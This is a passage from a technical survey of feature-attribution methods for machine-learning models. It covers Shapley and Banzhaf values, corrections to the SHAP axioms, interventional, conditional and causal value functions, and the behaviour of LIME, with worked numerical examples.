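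Multiplying the Banzhaf values by 8/6.5 makes them sum to 8, giving about (4.3, 1.8, 1.8). The uniqueness theorem implies that this rescaling must break another axiom, and it breaks linearity because the scaling factor differs from game to game.

Whether the missing 1.5 units matter depends on what the user does with the numbers. They would matter for an insurance premium, which is Sundararajan and colleagues' example in defense of completeness. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) treats completeness as the critical axiom for explanations because it connects the attributions to the quantity under study. It finds the rest of Shapley's justification weak in this setting, since the axioms govern how to combine the values v(S) and cannot correct a badly chosen v.

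A user who only wants to know which features to look at first may not need completeness, the requirement that the attributions have the correct total. Li and colleagues report that completeness often looks redundant for ranking features, and that rules without it have often done better in later tasks. *WeightedSHAP* (2022), for example, drops completeness and uses a semivalue, which averages marginal contributions with weights that depend only on coalition size. Its options therefore include both the Shapley and the Banzhaf weights.

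According to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), Banzhaf and Shapley rankings are often similar in practice, and Banzhaf values are convenient to compute for tree models. But the rankings can differ. If the model had an extra term 1.8x₄, both rules would attribute 1.8 to x₄ and leave the other attributions unchanged, so x₄ would rank last by Shapley value but second by Banzhaf value.

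The difference comes from the weights. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares them for a game with eight players. The Shapley value gives equal total weight to each coalition size, so a feature's contribution when the other seven are already present has a weight of 1/8. The Banzhaf value gives it 1/128, because the other seven can form 128 coalitions and each has the same weight. A simpler rule in the same guide counts only this last contribution. In the three-feature example it gives (8, 6, 6). These numbers add up to 20, so they are a poor way to divide 8, but each is the correct change in the prediction when that feature alone returns to its reference.

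Under Banzhaf values, but not Shapley values, a feature made by merging two others always gets the sum of their attributions. This property is called 2-efficiency. Suppose x₂ and x₃ are merged, so that they always switch on and off together. The merged feature's Banzhaf value is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Its Shapley value is also 3, but the separate Shapley values add up to 2 + 2 = 4. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) motivates the property with an example from text. One program may split "isn't" into "is" and "n't" while another leaves it whole, and this shouldn't affect how much influence the word has.

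The property covers only the merged feature, however. In the same merger, the Banzhaf value of x₁ rises from 3.5 to 5 and its Shapley value from 4 to 5. Users who know in advance which features belong together can instead choose the Owen value, which applies the Shapley value first between groups and then within them. With x₂ and x₃ in one group, it gives (5, 1.5, 1.5), which again sums to 8.

### The Banzhaf value as a fitted polynomial

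Patel and colleagues give a second reason to use Banzhaf values, which doesn't depend on liking the axioms. Consider the eight inputs in which each feature has either its explained value or its reference value. Among all linear functions, the one with the smallest total squared error on these inputs has the Banzhaf values as its weights. For the example it is

g = −1.5 + 3.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5x₃.

The squared errors of g sum to 18, compared with 60 for the function built from the Shapley values, 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃. But the Shapley function is exactly right at the explained input and at the reference, while g returns 5 at the explained input instead of 8. Giving up completeness therefore makes the approximation more accurate for the inputs in between but less accurate for the prediction being explained.

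No linear function can represent the joint effect properly, so Patel and colleagues extend the Banzhaf value to sets of features. For a pair i and j, the generalized index is the average of

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

over all coalitions T of the other features. It measures how much more the two features do together than separately. Each pair in the example gets 3, and the full set gets 6. In general, the index for sets of size k gives the coefficients of the highest-order terms in the best-fitting polynomial of degree k. The approximation is local only in the sense that it uses combinations of one input and one reference, all with equal weight. Inputs very close to the explained one play no special role.

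The index is also the only one that satisfies four axioms: symmetry, a version of 2-efficiency for sets, monotonicity and a limit condition. Monotonicity requires a set's index to rise if its joint contribution rises for some coalition and falls for none. The limit condition makes the index of the full set equal to the joint effect of all the features, which is 6 here.

In one film review, "not" and "bad" each had a negative influence on a random forest's prediction, but the pair had a strongly positive one. A list of single-word attributions would not have shown this. The forest classified 73% of unseen reviews correctly. A second test used census data that record education twice, as a category and as a number. For one person, the Shapley-based interactions of these two features with marital status were −0.032 and 0.123, which sum to 0.091. After Patel and colleagues merged the two features,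 the interaction was 0.161. Under the generalized Banzhaf index, the merged feature's interaction equalled the sum of the two separate interactions, as the index's axioms guarantee.

### The SHAP axioms and their correction

Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a different set of axioms, which omits linearity. They represent the input being explained as a list of 0s and 1s marking which features are present.

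- Local accuracy: the attributions plus the output with no features present sum to the prediction. This is completeness again.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the explained input gets 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every coalition, its attribution must not fall.

Missingness is mostly a technical condition, while consistency matters to people who compare models. Suppose a bank retrains its credit model, and income now adds more to the output whichever other features are present. Without consistency, income's attribution could fall, and the bank might conclude that the new model relies less on income. Sarpong and Commey note that a common importance score for decision trees, which adds up the improvement from each split, can fail in this way.

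Lundberg and Lee stated that only Shapley values satisfy these three axioms. They adapted a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young, which also assumes symmetry, and claimed that consistency makes symmetry redundant in their setting. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), shows that symmetry is not redundant there.

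The counterexample is a model with two features that returns 3 if both are present, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. Suppose a method removes the features in a fixed order and credits each one with the resulting drop in output. The first gets 3 − 1 = 2 and the second gets 1 − 0 = 1. These sum to 3, so local accuracy holds. Consistency also holds, because each attribution is a single marginal contribution and so cannot fall when all of the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. Yet the two features get different attributions even though they are interchangeable. The example also refutes Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

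Simply adding symmetry to the list makes the axioms contradict one another. Suppose a model returns 1 with either of two features alone and 2 with both. If only the first is present in the explained input, the prediction is 1. Missingness gives the absent feature 0, and symmetry gives the present one 0 as well because the features are interchangeable. But local accuracy requires the two values to add up to 1.

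Van Batenburg's solution is restricted symmetry, which compares only features present in the explained input and considers only coalitions of such features. The thesis restricts consistency similarly. It also corrects the printed formula, whose weights counted absent features. If two of three features are present and each adds 1, the printed formula gives them 0.5 each instead of 1.

These changes make the theorem true. Shapley values are then the only attributions that satisfy local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. The proof turns each model and input into a game among the present features. Restricted consistency ensures that the attributions depend only on this game, and the remaining conditions then match those of Young's theorem.

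Standard Shapley values already satisfy symmetry, so the correction changes their justification but not the values people have computed. It matters to anyone choosing a method by its axioms, and the three-axiom version still circulates, for example in Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey. The corrected theorem also lets users who doubt the disputed linearity axiom derive the same formula using consistency instead, which has a more obvious purpose.

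### Starting from the simplest models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object to the usual axioms for a different reason. If a model depends on a single feature, completeness and dummy give that feature the whole difference in prediction from the reference, and give the others 0. If the method also satisfies linearity and the model varies smoothly, each attribution equals the model's slope in that feature times the feature's distance from the reference, plus a remainder. They prove that the remainder is small if the model is nearly linear and the attributions don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. They conclude that every method satisfying these axioms resembles Gradient × Input, an older method that multiplies slopes by feature values, and may share its faults, such as a tendency to highlight the edges in an image whatever the model does.

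This conclusion is too strong for models with large interactions. In the example f = 2x₁ + 6x₁x₂x₃, the slopes at (1, 1, 1) are 8, 6 and 6, while the Shapley values are 4, 2 and 2. Their limit on the remainder is at least 36 here, which rules out very little when the whole prediction is 8. The limit is tight for a nearly linear model, but most people would already accept slope times distance as the right answer in that case.

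Their alternative, which keeps only linearity, starts with a model that returns 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. Inside the rectangle, x₁ lies between a and b, and x₂ lies between c and d. If x₁ is within its range, it gets an attribution of d − c, the length of the other side, and otherwise it gets 0. They reason that when the range for x₂ is wide, nearly every input falls within it, so the output depends mostly on x₁.

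Any continuous model can be approximated by a sum of such rectangles on a fine grid, each multiplied by the model's value there. By linearity, the attribution for the sum is the sum of the attributions for its terms, and a continuity assumption extends this to an infinitely fine grid. The attribution of x₁ is then the model's average output with x₁ held at its value in the input being explained and the other features spread uniformly, which is a point on the partial dependence plot. Other attributions for the rectangles lead to other known methods, including the M-plot.

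The function f = 2x₁ + 6x₁x₂x₃, with features ranging from 0 to 1, shows what the approach gives up. The attributions at (1, 1, 1) are 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which need not add up to any particular total. An unused fourth feature gets 1.75, the model's average output, because holding it fixed leaves that average unchanged. An auditor could not accept this. The framework allows subtracting the average from every attribution, which solves the problem by giving 1.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0. But the reason for subtracting it is that unused features should get 0, so the dummy axiom returns as a condition on the rectangles.

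### Axioms for concepts

An individual input, such as a single pixel, sometimes means little, so a user may prefer to ask how much "stripes" matter when a model labels a photograph "zebra". *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms for such questions. The model h returns +1 or −1 for each example x, which has probability p(x), and a concept c gives each example a score from −1 (absent) to +1 (present).

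Their linearity axiom applies to examples rather than to games or models. It requires a concept's importance to be a sum of one term per example, where each term depends only on that example's h(x), c(x) and p(x). This suits a user who wants to trace the total back to particular photographs.

Recursivity requires the total to stay the same if someone splits an example into two with the same label and concept score, whose probabilities add up to the original one. Without it, storing a photograph as two half-weight copies could change the result. Together the two axioms imply that each term is proportional to its example's probability, at least for rational probabilities, so the measure has the form

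M = Σ p(x) × s(h(x), c(x)).

The third axiom, similarity, requires s to be high when the concept and the label agree and low when they don't. Many functions satisfy these axioms, whereas Shapley's axioms allow only one. Feng and colleagues define three measures, and the last two also divide by the share of examples that meet a condition.

Suppose a model labels 10 of 100 equally likely photographs "zebra", and 40 photographs show stripes, including all 10 of those.

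| Measure | Question | Value for stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of h(x)c(x) | How well do label and concept agree overall? | 0.4 |
| Average of c(x) where h(x) = 1 | Is the concept necessary for the label? | 1 |
| Average of h(x) where the concept is present | Is the concept sufficient for the label? | −0.5 |

The model never predicts "zebra" without stripes, but it doesn't classify most striped things as zebras. A single importance score would hide this difference between necessity and sufficiency. Feng and colleagues also use the distinction to interpret two earlier methods that need access to a network's internals. Under certain assumptions, TCAV, which measures how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction inside the network, corresponds to necessity. Completeness-aware explanation, which tests how well concepts alone can reproduce the model's labels, corresponds to sufficiency.

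None of the three axioms requires a score of zero for a feature that never affects the model's output, as the dummy axiom does. The measures compare labels with concepts across a set of examples, without testing how the model responds when an input changes. If all 10 photographs labeled "zebra" showed grass, grass would score 1 for necessity, even if erasing it left the model's labels unchanged.

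## Choosing what it means for a feature to be absent

Once someone has chosen v, the Shapley axioms allow only one way to divide v(N) among the features. In most uses of game theory, v is a fact about the world, because a coalition of voters or firms can act without the others. For a model, the analyst has to decide what v(S) means for every coalition S that lacks a feature. Different decisions give different attributions, all of which are Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models.

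### Three value functions

Let x be the input being explained, x′ a reference input, and R the features outside the coalition S. Gevaert and Saeys list ten ways of removing features, one of which retrains the model without them. Three matter most here:

- Single-reference: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R). The absent features take their values from one chosen input, such as a typical applicant or a black image.
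- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The absent features take their values from a randomly drawn reference, and v(S) is the average output over such draws. The draw ignores x_S.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) ∣ X_S = x_S]. This is the average output among cases that share the explained values of the features in S.

(Subtracting a constant, so that v is 0 for the empty coalition, doesn't affect the attributions.)

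The interventional and conditional versions agree when the features are independent and the references come from the same distribution as the data. The condition X_S = x_S fixes the present features, so the conditional version equals E[f(x_S, X_R) ∣ X_S = x_S]. Under independence, conditioning on X_S does not change the distribution of X_R, so we can drop the condition. This leaves E[f(x_S, X_R)], the interventional version. The same argument holds for every S, so the two games are identical and have the same Shapley values.

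Sarpong and Commey write that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which is too strong. Suppose (x₁, x₂) is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The features are dependent, since x₁ = 1 forces x₂ to be 0. But each feature averages 0 whatever the other's value, so the two versions agree for f = x₁ + x₂. They still differ for some other models, such as f = x₂².

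### What the prediction is compared with

The model f = x₁x₂ returns 1 at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), changing either feature alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). With the reference (1, 0), x₁ is already 1, and changing x₂ to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 regardless of which feature is considered first. The attributions become (0, 1), although the model, the input and the axioms are the same.

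Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) treat an attribution as the answer to a contrastive question about why the model gave one output instead of another. One of their examples is a moving company's program that computes this function, where x₁ = 1 means that an applicant is male and x₂ = 1 means that the applicant is a good lifter. A man who lifts well gets the recommendation because of both features when he is compared with a woman who lifts badly, but only because of his lifting when he is compared with a man who lifts badly.

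Merrick and Taly prove that interventional attributions are the average of the single-reference attributions, which follows from linearity. In their data, 10% of applicants are (0, 0), 40% are (1, 0), 50% are (1, 1), and nobody is (0, 1). A reference of (1, 1) is identical to the explained applicant, so it gives both features 0. The average is therefore

0.1 × (1/2, 1/2) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 0) = (0.05, 0.45).

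Other ways of drawing the absent values give other results for the same prediction:

| Source of the absent values | x₁ (male) | x₂ (good lifter) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual applicants (interventional) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Each feature drawn separately from its own distribution | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| All combinations equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Applicants who match on the present features (conditional) | 0.028 | 0.472 | 0.5 |

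The sums differ because the average prediction differs. The second and third rows include women who lift well as possible references, although the data contain no such women.

Giving every possible value of a feature equal weight can produce a strange comparison. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave one well-educated person a low chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. With uniformly drawn references, almost the whole attribution, −0.79, went to capital gains. The person had none, like over 90% of the people in the data. A uniform draw almost never gives exactly zero, so the method was comparing this person with people who had large capital gains.

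The reference should match the question the explanation is meant to answer. In another of their cases, a model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for a loan applicant, who was rejected as a result. The applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00 when the reference was all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was only accepted applications. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. The comparison with accepted applications is more useful to someone asking why other people got loans.

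Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a reference that matches the applicant on features the applicant can't change, such as age. The explanation then concerns only the other features. But age gets an attribution of zero by construction, so the zero isn't evidence that the model ignores age.

Averaging over many references can also hide a feature's effect. For a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals. Yet it had the largest attribution, ignoring sign, in over 60% of the comparisons with a single reference. The hour raised the prediction relative to some references and lowered it relative to others, so the effects largely cancelled. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the attributions before relying on the mean. They also tried grouping references that give similar attributions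 and reporting a mean for each group.

### Credit for features the model never uses

The conditional version can give credit to an unused feature even when that feature isn't an exact copy of a used one. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the model f = y² and the following distribution, where ε is a very small probability:

| Probability | x | y | f = y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
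| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is about 2.5, so the attributions for the input (5, 5) must sum to about 22.5. Only one row has x = 5, so knowing x raises the expected output to 25, and so does knowing y. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets all 22.5. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets about 11.25, although the model never uses x. The interventional attributions are 0 for x and about 22.5 for y.

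They found the same effect in real data on 442 diabetes patients, which recorded ten features and how far the disease had progressed a year later. Their linear model gave nonzero weights only to body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional attributions were also nonzero for the seven unused features, whereas single-reference attributions were exactly zero for all seven.

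They computed the conditional version by taking v(S) to be the average prediction for patients who exactly matched the explained patient on the features in S. This creates another problem when each of the explained patient's values is unique in the data, because any single feature then identifies the patient. The first feature in any order moves v from the average prediction to f(x), and the rest add nothing. Each of the n features comes first in 1/n of the orders, so each gets (f(x) − average)/n, whatever the model is. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data makes the values unique, so body mass index and sex come out equally important.

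Counting near matches as matches avoids this. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, but the attributions changed with the tolerance and they had no clear basis for choosing one. The equal shares result from estimating the conditional distribution with exact matches, but the 11.25 for x comes from the conditional version itself and would remain even if we knew the distribution perfectly.

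Conditional attributions can even have a misleading sign. In the model f = 100x + y, raising y always raises the output. But if the points (x, y) = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, the conditional attribution of y falls from about 16.1 at (1, 0) to about −7.9 at (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, which adds 100 to the output.

### Axioms at three levels

Conditional Shapley values satisfy the dummy axiom for the game but not for the model. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, extend this distinction to the other axioms by stating each one at three levels. For dummy they are:

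- From model to game: if f never depends on feature i, then v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S.
- From game to attribution: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φᵢ = 0.
- From model to attribution: if f never depends on feature i, then φᵢ = 0.

The first two statements together imply the third. Yeh and colleagues prove a similar result for linearity, symmetry and completeness. Shapley's theorem concerns only the step from game to attribution. The conditional version passes that step but fails the step from model to game, as in the example, where v is 2.5 for the empty coalition and 25 for x alone. The single-reference and interventional versions pass both steps.

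These levels are easy to mix up. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, lists the model-to-attribution form of the dummy axiom as a property of Shapley values in general, although conditional Shapley values can violate it.

Even in the interventional version, symmetry in the model may not carry over to the game. Suppose f = x + y, where x and y are independent and each is 1 or 2. If x is 2 with probability 0.9 and y is 2 with probability 0.5, the attributions at (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure, since f is symmetric in x and y. Janzing and colleagues reply that the feature whose value is farther from its average should get more credit for moving the output away from the average. That seems right if the user wants to compare with the average. A user who wants equal attributions can choose a reference with the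 same value for both features.

Conditional attributions are linear as long as the list of features and the distribution stay fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi also report a violation of linearity, but they give each model its own list of features, treating y² as a model with only the feature y and x as a model with only the feature x. If both games include both features, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to the 13.25 it gets for y² + x. Someone who averages attributions over the trees in a forest should therefore include every feature for every tree, even those the tree doesn't use.

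### A uniqueness theorem for the whole procedure

Sundararajan and Najmi call the single-reference version Baseline Shapley, and they prove a uniqueness theorem that covers the whole route from model to attribution. Apart from minor technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and two further axioms:

- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point does not change the attributions. A temperature should matter equally in Celsius and Fahrenheit.
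- Demand monotonicity: if f never falls when feature i rises, then raising feature i in the explained input never lowers its attribution.

They treat completeness as part of the attribution problem itself. The theorem requires completeness because doubling every attribution would still satisfy the other five axioms.

The proof reduces attribution to a cost-sharing problem, for which economists already had a uniqueness theorem. Affine scale invariance allows shifting and flipping the features so that the reference is zero and no explained value is negative. The model then equals the difference of two functions, neither of which decreases when a feature increases. The economists' theorem determines the attributions for each function, and linearity then determines them for the model.

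Replacing demand monotonicity with another axiom, proportionality, makes Integrated Gradients the only method that satisfies the axioms. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values if f depends only on their sum and the reference is zero. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the input. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), with reference (0, 0), it gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Neither pair is obviously better, but Baseline Shapley needs only the model's outputs, while Integrated Gradients needs useful slopes, which a decision tree doesn't have.

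The theorem also assumes that the reference has already been chosen. For f = x₁x₂, (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) are both Baseline Shapley attributions under different references, and the axioms give no basis for choosing between those references.

### Inputs that never occur

The single-reference and interventional versions combine values from two inputs, and the result may be unlike anything in the data. In the hiring example, comparing (1, 1) with (0, 0) requires querying the model at (0, 1), a woman who lifts well. No such applicant appears in the data, so the model has to extrapolate.

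Suppose a second model returns −10 at (0, 1) and otherwise matches the first. Both models give the same output for every applicant in the data, but the interventional attributions change from (0.05, 0.45) to (0.55, −0.05), so good lifting now seems to count slightly against an applicant. The conditional attributions stay at (0.028, 0.472) because they depend only on inputs that occur in the data. Yeh and colleagues describe a similar risk for images. If a classifier tends to label pictures with many random black pixels "dog", then blacking out pixels partly measures that tendency. Someone can also exploit queries on unrealistic inputs to make explanations deliberately misleading.

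This is a good argument against interventional attributions, but an input that is missing from the data may still be possible. If we change the −10 to 1, the second model recommends every good lifter regardless of sex. Its interventional attributions are then (0, 0.5), which correctly shows that it ignores sex. The conditional attributions are still (0.028, 0.472), so they can't distinguish this model from the one that would reject a woman who lifts well. An auditor needs to distinguish the two models because the first such woman may apply tomorrow.

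### Estimating what goes with what

The conditional version avoids such inputs only if the analyst knows how the absent features are distributed given the present ones. With ten features there are 1,022 coalitions other than the empty and full ones, and each requires its own conditional average. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compare six kinds of estimate:

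- Assume independence, which gives the interventional version.
- Average over training cases that resemble the explained one on the present features.
- Assume a distribution of a known form, such as a normal distribution, and fit it to the data.
- Train a generative model to fill in the absent features.
- Train a separate regression for each coalition, to predict f from the present features.
- Train a single regression for all coalitions, with the absent features masked.

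The regressions work because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. Olsen and colleagues recommend assuming a distribution if the analyst can specify it almost correctly, and otherwise using a generative model or a regression similar in form to the explained model. Regressions often take longer to train than methods that draw samples, but then produce explanations faster. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies large models for tabular data to this estimation problem.

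A poor estimate can give credit to an unused feature even when the exact conditional attribution is zero. Yeh and colleagues tested f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with a third, unused feature, all three independent and normally distributed with variance 1. For the input (3, −3, 10), the correct attributions are 30, 30 and 0, and the two versions agree. But x₃ = 10 is so extreme that hardly any other case comes near it. An estimate based on similar cases therefore treats x₃ = 10 as identifying this input, which raises the expected output to almost 60.

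With about 1,000 cases, both a sampling estimate and a regression gave x₃ more credit than x₁ and x₂ got on average. With more than 10,000 cases, the sampling estimate for x₃ was close to zero, but the regression still gave x₃ too much credit with 100,000. Yeh and colleagues prove that minimizing the regression's error on the training data leads to the exact-match average, the same estimate that gave equal shares in the diabetes data. A regression that smooths enough may avoid this problem, and Olsen and colleagues found some regressions accurate and stable. Outliers like this one are still a good test of any conditional estimate.

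### The causal argument for intervention

Lundberg and Lee used the interventional version only as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the right version. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program. The real attributes may influence one another, but only the entered numbers cause the program's output, and changing one of them doesn't change the others.

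To find the effect of the inputs in S, we should therefore ask what happens if someone sets them to x_S. In causal notation this is E[f(X) ∣ do(X_S = x_S)]. Since the other inputs, X_R, keep their usual joint distribution, this equals the interventional version, E[f(x_S, X_R)]. Conditioning on X_S = x_S would also change the distribution of X_R if those inputs depend on X_S. The argument doesn't require knowing what causes what outside the computer.

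They also run experiments on linear models, including models fitted to smartphone motion data. They measure an attribution's error as its distance from the feature's weight times the feature's deviation from its average. Interventional values had much smaller errors than conditional ones, but this was inevitable because the standard is itself the interventional attribution for a linear model. The causal argument is more convincing than the experiments. It settles which version describes how the program uses its inputs, but not whether that is what the user wants to know.

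*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) applies the same do-notation to the real attributes instead of the entered numbers. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Fixing a person's education has different consequences under each version:

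- The interventional version leaves seniority unchanged, although more education leads to more seniority.
- The conditional version adjusts both seniority and age, although giving people degrees does not change their age.
- The causal version, v(S) = E[Y ∣ do(X_S = x_S)], adjusts seniority but not age. Y is the salary, or the model's output if that is what needs explaining.

The causal version can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose education and seniority always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns seniority. If education determines seniority, each feature gets a causal attribution of 0.25 at (1, 1). If seniority determines education, education gets 0 and seniority gets 0.5. The data are identical in both cases, so the analyst must learn the causal direction from another source. Parafita and colleagues assume a known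 causal graph and require that every v(S) can be computed from the graph and the data.

### Compromises

Yeh and colleagues propose multiplying the model's output by the probability of the input, or by its density if the features are continuous, so that v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) × p(x_S, x′_R). They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies their axioms, one of which limits the influence of improbable inputs. In the hiring example, with reference (0, 0), this value function gives each feature an attribution of 0.25. Changing the model's output at (0, 1) to −10 doesn't affect the attributions, because that input has probability zero.

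The drawback is that the attributions now divide the product of prediction and probability instead of the prediction itself, so even a model that always returns 1 gets attributions that sum to 0.4 in this example. A test on photographs removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured what remained of the model's output. Lower is better, and the new version averaged 0.549 against 0.504 for Baseline Shapley. The new version did better only when the test measured output times density, with 0.207 against 0.27. This suggests that it is good at explaining a quantity that few users want explained.

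*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead separates the effect of the model from the effect of dependencies between features. A simple way to see both effects is to compute the interventional and conditional attributions and subtract the first from the second. For f = y² above, the interventional attributions are 0 for x and 22.5 for y. The conditional version adds 11.25 to x and takes 11.25 from y, so all the credit for x comes from its dependence on y in the data.

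Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional v but average only over orders in which causes precede their effects. If education determines seniority in the example above, education comes first and gets the whole 0.5. The method gives up the symmetry axiom and requires some causal knowledge, though less than the causal version does.

### A rule for choosing

Chen and colleagues choose between the interventional and conditional versions by asking whether the explanation should be true to the model or to the data. The same approach extends to the other two versions:

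| What the user wants to know | Value function | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How the program uses its inputs, compared with a group of cases | Interventional | Unrealistic inputs |
| Why the output differs from that of one particular case | Single-reference | An irrelevant reference, and unrealistic inputs |
| What the known features reveal about the output | Conditional | Credit for unused features, and estimation error |
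| How changing the real attributes would affect the output | Causal | Wrong causal assumptions |

The interventional version suits an auditor who asks whether a lender's program uses ethnicity. If the auditor asks instead whether the program's outputs are related to ethnicity, perhaps through postcodes, the conditional version is more suitable, but it doesn't show which input accounts for the relationship.

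For the first two rows, the analyst should next choose the reference by completing the sentence "why this output instead of ...", then look at some of the combined inputs that the method queries. If many are unrealistic, it may help to use references closer to the explained input or to switch strongly dependent features on and off as a group. For the conditional version, the analyst should check the estimate on simulated data with an independent, unused feature, which should get zero attribution. If the interventional and conditional attributions still differ substantially when both use the same data, the analyst should report both and explain which question each answers.

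## Choosing a simple local model or a sufficient rule

Many users don't need to divide a prediction among the features. An engineer may want a simple formula that imitates the model for inputs similar to a given one, and LIME fits such a formula. A rejected applicant may want to know which facts were enough to settle the decision, and anchors and abductive explanations are two ways to identify them.

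### LIME as a weighted regression

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse LIME's default version for tables of continuous features. To explain one prediction of a model f with d features, it takes five steps:

1. Split each feature's range into bins that hold equal shares of the data. The default is four bins.
2. Generate new inputs, 5,000 by default. For each feature separately, pick a bin at random and draw a value inside it.
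3. Recode each new input as 0s and 1s, with zⱼ = 1 if feature j falls in the same bin as in the explained input.
4. Give each new input the weight exp(−m/2ν²), where m is the number of features that fall in a different bin. The width ν sets the size of the neighbourhood, and its default is √(0.75d).
5. Query f at the new inputs and find the coefficients that minimize the weighted sum of (f(x) − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − β_d z_d)².

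LIME then reports the largest of the coefficients β₁ to β_d. (The default fit also penalizes large coefficients slightly, which makes almost no difference at the default width.)

As the number of generated inputs grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values for any bounded model. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for these values amounts to a difference between two averages:

βⱼ = (weighted average of f where zⱼ = 1) − (weighted average of f where zⱼ = 0).

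With a finite sample, the coefficients vary from run to run. A later section covers this error, and *GLIME* (2023) proves a bound on it.

Linearity follows from the formula, because averages are linear. The formula also gives any unused feature a coefficient of 0, because LIME draws the features independently and its weights keep them independent, so the other features have the same distribution in both averages. If each feature is either on or off, interchangeable features also get equal coefficients. LIME must then lack completeness, since only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. With a very large width, all the weights are equal and the coefficients are the Banzhaf values, which were also the weights of a best-fitting linear function.

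Completeness also fails because two inputs in the same bins get the same coefficients, even if f returns quite different predictions for them.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when f is linear, each LIME coefficient is the feature's weight in f times a number that depends only on the bins. This number is the feature's mean in the bin that contains the explained value, minus the average of its means in the other bins. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and its explained value is 1. With four bins, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, so LIME multiplies the weight by 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33. With five bins, the value 1 falls in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the means of the other bins also average 0, so the coefficient is 0 whatever the weight. In their experiments on a linear model with ten features, changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close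 to zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) studied a variant of LIME that weights new inputs by their actual distance from the explained one. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight unused features, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1 at width 1, and the coefficient of x₂ was practically zero at width 0.53. Both features affect f equally, so the sizes of LIME's coefficients are a poor guide to importance even for a linear model.

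### How the width can reverse a sign

In the default version, the width has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model, but it matters when features interact. One example is the prediction at (1, 1) for f = 2 − 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. LIME samples all four combinations equally often, and the default width is √1.5, or about 1.22.

| Input | f | Weight at width 1.22 | Weight at width 0.5 |
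|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

At the default width, the weighted average of f is 3/1.72 = 1.75 where x₁ = 1 and 2 where x₁ = 0, so the coefficient of x₁ is −0.25. At width 0.5, the average where x₁ = 1 rises to 3/1.14 = 2.64, and the coefficient becomes +0.64. The coefficient changes sign at a width of about 0.85.

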